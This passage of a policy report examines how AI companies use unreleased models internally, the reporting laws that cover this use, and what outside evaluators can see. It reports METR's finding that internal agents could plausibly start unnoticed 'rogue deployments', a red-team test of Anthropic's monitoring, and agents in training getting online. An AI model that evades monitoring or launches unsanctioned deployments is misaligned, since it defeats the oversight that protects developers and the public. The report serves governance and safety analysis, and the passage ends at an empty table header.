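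The elicitation gain is therefore a poor guide to when risk arises. It measures how much a test underestimated the model's capabilities, and that error affects every decision that relied on the test. To tell whether the risk arose before or after release, an observer would need to know when people inside the company first used the better elicitation method.

### Safety margins

Developers can reply that they don't need to find every ability before release if they leave room for those they miss. METR's 2024 work was partly an attempt to find out how much room that should be. The rule is simple:

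**trigger level = dangerous level − safety margin**

The company strengthens its safeguards when a model's score reaches the trigger level, which is set below the dangerous level. The margin between the two levels should cover the largest gain that anyone is likely to find before the next test, plus the test's error. If experts judge a score of 60% dangerous, METR's results would suggest a margin of 8 points for later elicitation plus about 6 for error, which would put the trigger at about 46%.

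A company could also set the margin in terms of compute-equivalent gain. If its models gain 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 is worth 7 points and one with a gain of 20 is worth 13. If their effects multiplied, the two together would be worth 20 points, though Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined techniques give less. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to predict such gains for use in safety policies, but they say much of the work was guesswork.

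An evaluator can also build in a margin by judging which changes its finding covers. METR had concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain serious risks. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked that nothing important had changed in its design, training incentives or access to tools. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and the earlier conclusion held.

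Basing the margin on past gains works if new gains resemble old ones. ARC-AGI-3 allows a rough check, though its games are harmless and the scores come from different sets of them. Sol gained 25 points in July. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness in September, so with a 25-point margin its expected maximum would have been 87.7%, but it reached 99.9%. At low effort, the expected maximum would have been 42.5%, but Astra scored 98.0% in the other harness. A margin of 81 points would have covered every setting. However, subtracting 81 points from a dangerous level of 60% would put the trigger below zero, so the company would have to treat every model as dangerous.

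Margins are also hard to apply to a score of zero. A model that fails The Last Ones with 10 million tokens might succeed with 30 million or might never succeed, and it scores zero either way. Giving credit for each completed stage of the attack would help distinguish these cases.

Testing harder to reduce the gap is probably better than guessing its size. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing versions that rarely refuse, fine-tuning them further for the ability in question, and working closely with the staff who trained the model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the general principle of testing with a stand-in at least as dangerous as the people or models the company is worried about. An evaluator with better tools than any attacker sets a real upper limit on what attackers could do with the model, until their tools improve. The discussion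 of the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* raises the problem that evaluators who don't develop the best methods may give false reassurance, while those who develop them in public also help everyone else get more out of the models.

Because methods keep improving, the Frontier Model Forum suggests treating test results as valid only for a limited time. An expiry date is more useful than a large margin when the company still controls the model, because the company can test again and tighten the safeguards for staff or customers. If someone has stolen the weights, or the company has published them, a new test can't change what people do with their copies. The original margin then has to cover every technique people later find for that model.

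## What companies must report about internal use, and to whom

Usually only the company knows when its staff started using a model, how much computing power they gave it, and how far ahead of the public version it was. California has required some reporting on internal use since January 2026, and the European Union's rules arguably require some as well. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

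### The rules in four jurisdictions

The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The reporting duties on internal use apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

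| Rules | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Recipient | What the public may read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer has assessed catastrophic risk from internal use | Summary of the assessment | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services | The developer's general safety framework, but no summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Same |
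| Illinois, SB 315 | Same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Summary, and an audit of compliance | Every three months or an agreed schedule for summaries | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Framework and redacted audit report, both from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer places a model with systemic risk on the market, which may include some internal use | Safety framework, and a detailed report on the model | At market placement, then after material changes | European AI Office | No duty to publish the reports in full |

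California's law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The company must still make some assessments, because the law requires it to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and manages this risk. But the company writes the framework itself, and the law sets no minimum content for the summary.

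An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internal models public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of this requirement among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum equals about half an hour of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which totaled $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026.

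The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's text but gives the regulator slightly more power. A developer needs the regulator's agreement to report less often than every three months. The regulator may also pass summaries to other government bodies, whereas California's provision on sharing mentions only incident reports and employees' reports. Large developers must register every two years and name their owners and contacts, but they don't have to list their models. Lawmakers weakened the penalties here too. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment cut the maximum to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, a tenth of the original amounts.

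Illinois adds the only mandatory outside check. It is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must get access to all the material it reasonably needs. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law, including the duty to send quarterly summaries, but not whether its internal models are safe. The company must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

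The audits and the framework duty start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty to send summaries has no separate start date, so it presumably begins when the law takes effect in January 2027. Companies would then have to send Illinois summaries of their assessments for a year before the state required them to explain how they make those assessments.

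The European rules are harder to apply to internal use. The AI Act covers general-purpose models that a company places on the market, and the Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper argue that most internal models in real use would be covered. They rely on a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act), under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not extend to speeding up commercial AI development.

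Kwon and Casper nevertheless expect the AI Office to receive mainly a high-level framework for models that stay internal, because the detailed report is due only when a model is placed on the market. These two conclusions are in some tension, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. Delaney and colleagues also call the EU's position on internal use less clear-cut than the states' position.

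The detailed report would be valuable because it must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. None of the state laws explicitly requires this.

### What the duties reveal about each indicator

| Indicator | Closest duty | What the regulator would learn | What the public would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents by stage | State incident reports, with a field for internal use | Only the most serious incidents | Anonymous totals, from 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois |
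| Internal-public gap | Quarterly summaries | The gap, if the company chooses to compare its models | Nothing |
| Release delay | Report that states require at release | The release date, but not when training ended or internal use began | The same |
| Share of computing power | None | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it | Nothing |
| Updates | State reports on "substantially modified" models, and updates to EU model reports | Changes that the company considers substantial | The state reports |
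| Gains found after release | Updates to EU model reports | Gains that the company considers material | Summaries of tests at release, which could serve as a baseline |

The release date in a state report may be earlier than the public release date. The states define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, so a limited release counts, although access for evaluation does not. A developer that released a model to selected companies in June and to everyone in September would have to file its first report in June.

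Incident reports have the tightest deadlines. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer has reason to believe a qualifying incident occurred. All three require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Staff at OpenAI noticed around 26 May 2026 that agents in training had got online, and the public learned of it on 26 August. If the incident had qualified, a report would have been due in California by 10 June and in New York, under its new law, by about 29 May.

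The incident may well not have qualified as a critical safety incident, which must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. None of the 13 known incidents inside developers is known to have killed or injured anyone, and none came near $1 billion in reported damage. Only the deception category could plausibly cover some of them, and a company could argue that its own case did not meet the criteria. State totals will therefore be a poor measure of how often internal models misbehave.

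### The three gaps that Kwon and Casper found

Kwon and Casper looked for weaknesses shared by the California, New York and EU rules and a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The first is unclear scope. In California and New York, a company's framework must cover the review of risks before the company uses a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. A company could describe months of heavy use as research and postpone the review.

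This gap is narrower than it first appears because the word "extensive" applies only to that review. The quarterly summary covers any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not the use is extensive. The bigger loophole in the summary requirement is the wording "any assessment".

The second gap Kwon and Casper identify is that the rules are designed for a fairly stable product, while internal models keep changing. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company can judge each change too small to report. The EU's Code has better triggers, since more training, more inference compute or access to new tools can prompt a new evaluation. However, the company still decides whether the changes have undermined its earlier safety argument.

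Quarterly reports can also miss the entire period when a model is used only internally. If a company files every 90 days and uses a model internally for 42 days before launch, a filing date falls within those 42 days only 47% of the time. Otherwise, the regulator would first read about the model after its launch.

The third gap is that a regulator may not know enough to ask for information. The clearest example is the proposed federal law, which would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know that the developer had a model worth examining. The law's ban on non-compliant deployment would not help, because it applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. New York's register partly solves this problem by identifying the companies, though not their internal models.

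Kwon and Casper suggest, among other remedies, basing duties on what a model does, such as work the company depends on or work with sensitive infrastructure. This test fits the risk well but relies on the company's description of the work. Limiting the total inference computing a model can use before it is assessed would be easier to check and harder to game, but it could cover a harmless model that does a lot of routine work and miss a dangerous one that runs briefly. Using both would probably work best, because the computing limit would still apply to companies that interpret the first test too generously.

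### Two proposals for fuller reports

Two proposals from April 2026 address what the laws leave open. Charnock and colleagues want companies to answer a list of questions about their internal models' capabilities, use, safeguards and governance every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly.

One question is what proportion of internal inference runs on internal models, averaged over the month before publication. The company may measure this in arithmetic operations, hours of chip use or tokens, and the choice can change the answer considerably. Suppose an unreleased model produces 1 million tokens and a smaller public model produces 4 million, but each token from the unreleased model takes five times as many operations. The unreleased model's share is 20% by tokens and 56% by operations.

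The definition of internal deployment is a bigger problem. Charnock and colleagues count a public model as internally deployed if staff use it for sensitive work such as AI research. If a company's staff used only its public model, and only for such work, the share would be 100% even though no inference ran on an unreleased model. The question should cover unreleased models separately to be a useful indicator of risk before release.

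Another broad question is how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, such as whether there has been a sudden improvement in hacking. Charnock and colleagues include this among their four priority disclosures. The other three are the behaviour that the company monitors and how it would respond, its safeguards, and the proportion of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews. They leave out the computing share, which seems reasonable because agents can do a great deal of work with a small share of a company's computing power. But a broad description of the capability gap would be hard to compare from one quarter to the next, so it would be much better to report both models' scores on the same test, with the same harness.

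Delaney and colleagues propose a single report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. It would probably suit Illinois too, where the wording on summaries is almost the same. Instead of answering a fixed list of questions, the company makes a safety case, which is a structured argument that its internal use is acceptably safe. The argument addresses three factors:

- **Means:** whether the model could cause serious harm without anyone noticing.
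- **Motive:** whether it is inclined to do so.
- **Opportunity:** whether its access and the company's monitoring would let it.

The company considers the same factors for employees who might misuse the model. It would have to report on any internal system riskier than all those it has released. A system could qualify because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or was trained in a way that makes harmful goals harder to rule out. If a new system invalidates the previous safety case, the company has 14 days to file an update. Otherwise it files quarterly, and the report can be short if little has changed.

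This proposal would reveal the internal-public gap more reliably than the current laws, because companies would have to argue that internal use adds little risk compared with publicly available systems. It also suggests reporting inference spending on AI research relative to researchers' salaries, which overlaps with GovAI's metrics. The proposal would also help measure release delay. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. Under the 14-day rule, a regulator could have had a report by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement, whereas a 90-day schedule could have delayed the report until 25 May.

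Charnock and colleagues' list makes trends easier to follow, because every company answers the same questions each time. Delaney and colleagues' report is better for deciding whether a particular system is safe to use, and it requires the company to present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusions. A regulator could ask for both in one document, with a page of standard figures followed by the safety case.

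### Trade secrets, security, burden and racing

Rivals could learn about a company's research strategy, including any large unannounced training run, from how it divides its computing power. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to regulators first and publishing some of them later. A delay protects secrets but makes a fast-moving indicator much less useful as a warning. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. At that pace, a figure published 90 days late would be about a tenth of the current one. Delayed publication is therefore adequate for studying trends, but the regulator needs the current figure.

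The industry totals that GovAI suggests publishing would protect secrets less well than they seem to, because there are so few large developers. If only two companies reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Publishing a range for each company, such as an internal share of "under 5%" or "5% to 20%", would probably reveal less to competitors while giving everyone else more information.

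The security objection is strongest for details of monitoring and access. Delaney and colleagues note that describing how a company catches disloyal employees could help them avoid detection, and recommend putting that description in a separate confidential annex. They also warn that a misbehaving model might read published reports. Both concerns justify withholding the design of a monitoring system, but they hardly apply to the date of first internal use or the share of computing power. The capability gap is somewhat more sensitive, since thieves who learn that it is very large would know the internal model is worth stealing.

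The reporting burden depends on what regulators ask for. Tests such as RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, take substantial computing power and are difficult to run reliably. Delaney and colleagues would let companies reuse recent results that are still valid. A company such as OpenAI should already have data on the division of its computing power and the date of first internal use. Preparing three nearly identical state summaries should also take little more work than preparing one.

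Publishing these figures could also intensify racing, if companies that see a rival moving more computing power to internal research feel compelled to do the same. Charnock and colleagues consider this a real risk and would put the figures in confidential reports. But companies already publish the most dramatic numbers, such as OpenAI's hundredfold rise. Publishing the share, which was probably still small, might have alarmed rivals less than publishing only the growth.

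Confidential filing resolves most of these objections, but outsiders then can't check the reports, and regulators may struggle to because the states receive summaries without the underlying test data. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks leave a record that others can later use against them. That seems optimistic, since the record matters only if somebody discovers what happened. A company may also avoid looking for problems it would have to report, a risk Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. The state laws increase this risk by requiring summaries only of assessments the company has made. Apart from the Illinois audits, outside checks depend mostly on companies voluntarily giving evaluators access.

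### Publication and enforcement so far

Companies send California the quarterly summaries through a secure website, which Cal OES describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. Even the incident reports sent to legislators and the governor may have passages removed to protect what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

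No company's quarterly summary appears to have become public by December 2026. California's first report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027. It will contain anonymous incident totals and need not include anything from the quarterly summaries. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* showed no such report filed as of August 2026.

California's Attorney General, the only official who can seek a penalty under SB 53, does not appear to have announced one for a missing or misleading summary. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. The lack of visible enforcement is weak evidence of compliance, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has filed a thorough summary, a single vague page or nothing. Companies could publish redacted versions of what they send to the state, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, and SB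 53 does not forbid this.

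## What evaluators and other outsiders can see

Outsiders besides state regulators can also learn something about internal models. The public can read what companies publish and test the products they sell. Journalists can also talk to employees. If a company gives them access, evaluators such as METR can test unreleased models and read internal records. Regulators can rely on reporting laws and sometimes have the legal power to demand documents.

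The public often learns about an internal model late and on the company's terms. In a risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model it has no plans to ship. The report covered the period to 15 July, so it was a month out of date when it appeared, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also disclosed that it had not run its bioweapon filters on contractors' chats for 11 months. Most of the press led with a different finding, so even published information can get little attention.

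Regulators can also get access to a model only after its developer has started using it internally. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that asks for a month of access to advanced models before release. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for at least 42 days before the company announced it. If officials had been given access 30 days before the announcement, staff would already have been using the model for at least 12 days. An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days, which would probably have covered the whole period of internal use.

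### METR's report on four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in the first half of 2026. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information, including how they use those models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR could also read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

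METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. This judgement concerns what the agents could have done, so METR could make it without catching one doing it. METR organised its findings by means, motive and opportunity, the three factors that Delaney and colleagues propose for companies' own reports.

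The work included tests of the companies' safeguards. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes one in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining he was a malicious version of Claude and looking for a way to start a rogue deployment unnoticed. This appears to be the exercise that METR's *Updates* dates to March 2026, in which one METR employee found several new weaknesses in a subset of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. The tester had to be inside the company to run this test. A human expert can show that a weakness exists, but not how likely a model would be to find and use it.

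METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, according to METR's thread as copied in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Readers therefore can't fully check METR's overall conclusion. They also can't assume that it applies to companies that did not take part, such as Microsoft.

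### What Anthropic removed

METR's next large investigation covered only Anthropic and went much deeper. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, spending on AI agents over time and internal staff surveys. It also held about 15 interviews. These details of METR's access come from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length.

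METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

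METR put the acceleration at 1.9 times, compared with 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. However, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. The steady rise of public scores is therefore weaker evidence against a growing gap between internal and public models than it seems, at least for Anthropic.

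METR's report also gives rare information on when training ended for three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. When the report came out on 5 November, Model 2 had gone unreleased for at least 97 days after training and Model 3 for at least 36. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 four days later. Because of the codenames, readers can't tell whether it was Model 3, Model 4 or something else, so they can't calculate its release delay.

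METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material included the detailed description of the data METR had seen, which was replaced with a summary, and the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. The redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In a few cases, METR never received the information because Anthropic considered it too sensitive to share.

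Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a good reason to withhold training methods, but a weaker one to withhold quantities such as spending on agents, from which a rival would learn little about how to build a better model.

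METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, METR could also freely publish its overall conclusions on risk, and it included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

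Anthropic had removed less from some earlier documents. METR (2025) compared full and redacted drafts of the company's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redacted passages in the equivalent report on Opus 4.6. Those reports were about whether a model might sabotage its developer's work, which involves fewer trade secrets than the speed of research. The increase in redactions may therefore reflect the subject more than a change in Anthropic's attitude.

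### Embedded evaluators and the accord's auditors

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. By the end of November both companies had signed up evaluators, but on very different terms.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own risk-assessment team's. Anthropic's staff can tell them almost anything except user data, legal matters and the design of the models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing, but it can require redactions in a few predefined categories.

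In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His objection is a fair reason for caution when the team finds no problems, since a small team can easily miss them. It matters less when the team does find a problem, as a single tester did at Anthropic in March.

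OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These are short pilots that give evaluators far less access than an employee has, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. That seems right if the pilots are the final arrangement, but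 OpenAI could still build on them. It already intends to run a second project with Transluce in early 2027, which would last eight weeks and give broader access.

The main arrangements of 2026 differ most in what an evaluator can publish.

| Evaluation | What the evaluator can see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | Top internal models, their reasoning, facts about internal use | Companies approve the non-public evidence |
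| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Broad summary only, and no disclosure of what OpenAI redacted |
| METR at Anthropic, 12 August to 29 October | Training, computing and test data, interviews | Anthropic can remove anything non-public, but METR can say so |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic, from October | Almost everything except user data, legal matters and model design | Redactions only in set categories |
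| Apollo at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents | No public results on internal-only models |

The restriction on Transluce is the most damaging for anyone trying to tell whether risk arises before or after release. A release gate doesn't cover models that OpenAI never releases, and the public won't learn what Transluce finds out about them.

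Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. It also encourages them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to a CNBC report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It is not settled how to pay these auditors, how much access to give them or whom they report to.

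The accord is worded so loosely that a company can choose a narrow project and count it as compliance. OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling the accord, and Punto Informatico describes Anthropic's arrangement with METR the same way. So far, the accord's auditors are the same evaluators that the companies had already promised to admit.

### How consent affects what gets reported

Evaluators who need an invitation can report only on the companies that invite them. Suppose three companies have internal models two months ahead of their public ones, and two others are six months ahead. The average gap is 3.6 months. If the two companies with the wider gaps decline, the published average is two months, even though the figure for each company in the report is correct.

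Companies also negotiate what evaluators investigate. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models and had asked to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as an example. The first phase OpenAI agreed to covers one training run. A thorough and honest report on that run could show little wrong even if the worst behaviour happened elsewhere in the company.

A company that redacts a report only to protect its trade secrets is still likely to remove much of what readers need, because the facts that best explain why research is speeding up are also the ones that would help a competitor most. The problem is worse if the evaluator can't mention the redactions. METR and Redwood Research accepted that condition in their July pilot at OpenAI, where they found new weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI got a 61-page report and the public got a broad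 summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators did not verify this.

Employees may also hold back information. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Apollo's agreement also lets it publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

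Money and future access can also influence an evaluator. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

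METR's record suggests that needing a company's consent doesn't prevent evaluators from reaching conclusions unwelcome to the company. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its claim about the dangers of automated research. In November, METR announced that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, while the company was preparing to sell shares and its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. Consent is more likely to limit readers to an honest conclusion on a narrow question, without enough evidence to check it.

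Companies have legitimate reasons to set conditions. Evaluators can be hacked, and they see secrets that rivals or foreign governments want. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Cooperation also improves the evaluators' work. Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about the speed of the company's research met frequently with METR's staff, and an evaluator acting against the company's wishes would be unlikely to get such meetings.

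Officials could use a legal demand to get evidence without a company's consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies and can compel them to hand over documents. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Officials could then check the evidence without revealing it to competitors, though they would need staff who can interpret it.

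### Evidence that needs no permission

Launch dates are the most reliable evidence that outsiders can collect on their own. They show how often customers get a new model and when a release delay ended, but not how many versions the company tried first or whether it has a better model in-house. Outsiders can also query a public model repeatedly to find out when unannounced changes were made, though not what those changes did.

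Independent benchmark runs show the minimum a public model can do with a given harness and budget. They are also the best basis for measuring later gains. An organisation that tests a model on launch day and keeps its tasks secret can repeat the test a year later without relying on the developer's figures. The first test has to happen on launch day because the developer may later change or withdraw the model. Dangerous abilities are harder to test this way, since safeguards may block the questions and a refusal looks much like inability.

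Job advertisements are weak evidence. If a company advertises for engineers to monitor thousands of internal agents, it probably has many agents or expects to. But outsiders can't tell from the advertisement how many agents there are or when they started work, and the company may never fill the post. A fall in advertisements for researchers could mean that agents are doing more of the research, or that the company is short of money.

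Satellite images show new buildings and cooling equipment at data centres, and planning documents often give their power supply. Together these put a rough upper limit on a site's computing power. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts including cooling, a 200-megawatt site can run at most 100,000 chips. The images don't show what the chips are doing, and even detailed electricity records might at best separate a large training run from inference. An agent working for an employee uses the same kind of chip as one working for a customer, so the two would probably look alike in those records.

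Accidents sometimes reveal AI systems that a company has not released. Fortune (2026) reports that the break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to disclose its unreleased research prototype. Such evidence is hard to dismiss because an outside victim can confirm part of what happened, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

Leaks and whistleblowers are the only sources on this list that regularly provide information from inside a company. They can establish that a model exists, that staff use it, or that the company kept an incident quiet, as with the German wiki. Leaked documents are stronger evidence than an insider's description. People who leak are rarely typical of the staff, and an employee usually sees only one part of the company.

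Even sincere insiders can misjudge quantities. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the pace of progress at the company as a whole had doubled. The two figures measure different things, since faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company equally, and METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. A journalist who heard only the first figure could easily mislead readers.

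### Which observer can see which indicator

Update frequency and later gains are generally the easiest indicators for the public to see, because both concern models that anyone can use. The internal-public gap and the internal share of computing power are generally the hardest. However, the public can see updates only after release, so the table below lists internal checkpoints separately. Later gains are only partly visible, because the public often lacks a comparable score from the day of release.

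For an evaluator with access to internal models, the gap becomes one of the easiest indicators to measure, since the evaluator can give both models the same test. The computing share remains difficult to measure because it requires records from the whole company. A company can choose to reveal a hidden quantity, as OpenAI did with its log-perplexity chart, but an indicator isn't observable if outsiders can see it only when the company chooses.

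In the table, "observable" means the observer can usually measure the indicator well enough to follow a trend. "Partly" means the observer gets some of the necessary facts, or gets them only for some companies. "Hidden" means the observer has at most an occasional figure. The column for evaluators assumes that a company has given them access to its models.

| Indicator | Public | Journalists with inside sources | Admitted evaluators | Regulators |
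|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents by stage | Partly: companies choose most of what to disclose | Partly: sources know of some undisclosed cases | Partly: the agreed scope may exclude some records | Partly: state laws cover only the most serious cases |
| Internal-public gap | Hidden: nobody outside can test an unreleased model | Partly: sources describe the gap but rarely have comparable scores | Observable: they can give both models the same test | Partly: companies may leave the comparison out of their summaries |
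| Release delay | Partly: the end date is public but the start date rarely is | Partly: staff may remember when they first used a model | Observable: they can ask for training and first-use dates | Partly: state filings give only the release date |
| Internal share of computing power | Hidden: published accounts combine internal use with research | Hidden: few employees know the company-wide split | Partly: METR saw spending on agents at one company | Hidden: no reporting law asks for it |
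| Updates to public models | Observable: launches have dates, and repeated queries catch some silent changes | Observable: they can use the same dates and tests as the public | Observable: they can compare the released version with the one they tested | Observable: they can follow launches and also receive reports of major changes |
| New internal checkpoints | Hidden: outsiders can't query them | Hidden: sources mention single models, not every version | Partly: companies select which checkpoints to share | Hidden: no reporting law requires a full list |
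| Gains found after release | Partly: anyone can retest a model, but the original test is often secret | Partly: sources may know when staff first found a method | Observable: they can repeat their own pre-release tests | Partly: EU updates cover only gains the company considers material |

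## Reading the indicators together

Someone who could observe every indicator would still have to interpret them together. A wider gap between internal and public models, for example, might mean that risk is moving into the company, or only that AI is improving faster everywhere. One way to tell such explanations apart is to write down what an observer would expect to see if each were true.

### Three explanations

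This section considers three hypotheses about the past year. The share of risk that arises before release, inside the company, may have grown, or the share that arises after release, among customers, may have grown instead. Risk may also have grown on both sides, with the shares roughly unchanged. An asterisk in the table marks a reading that fits more than one of these hypotheses.

| Indicator | Risk is moving before release | Risk is moving after release | Risk is growing on both sides |
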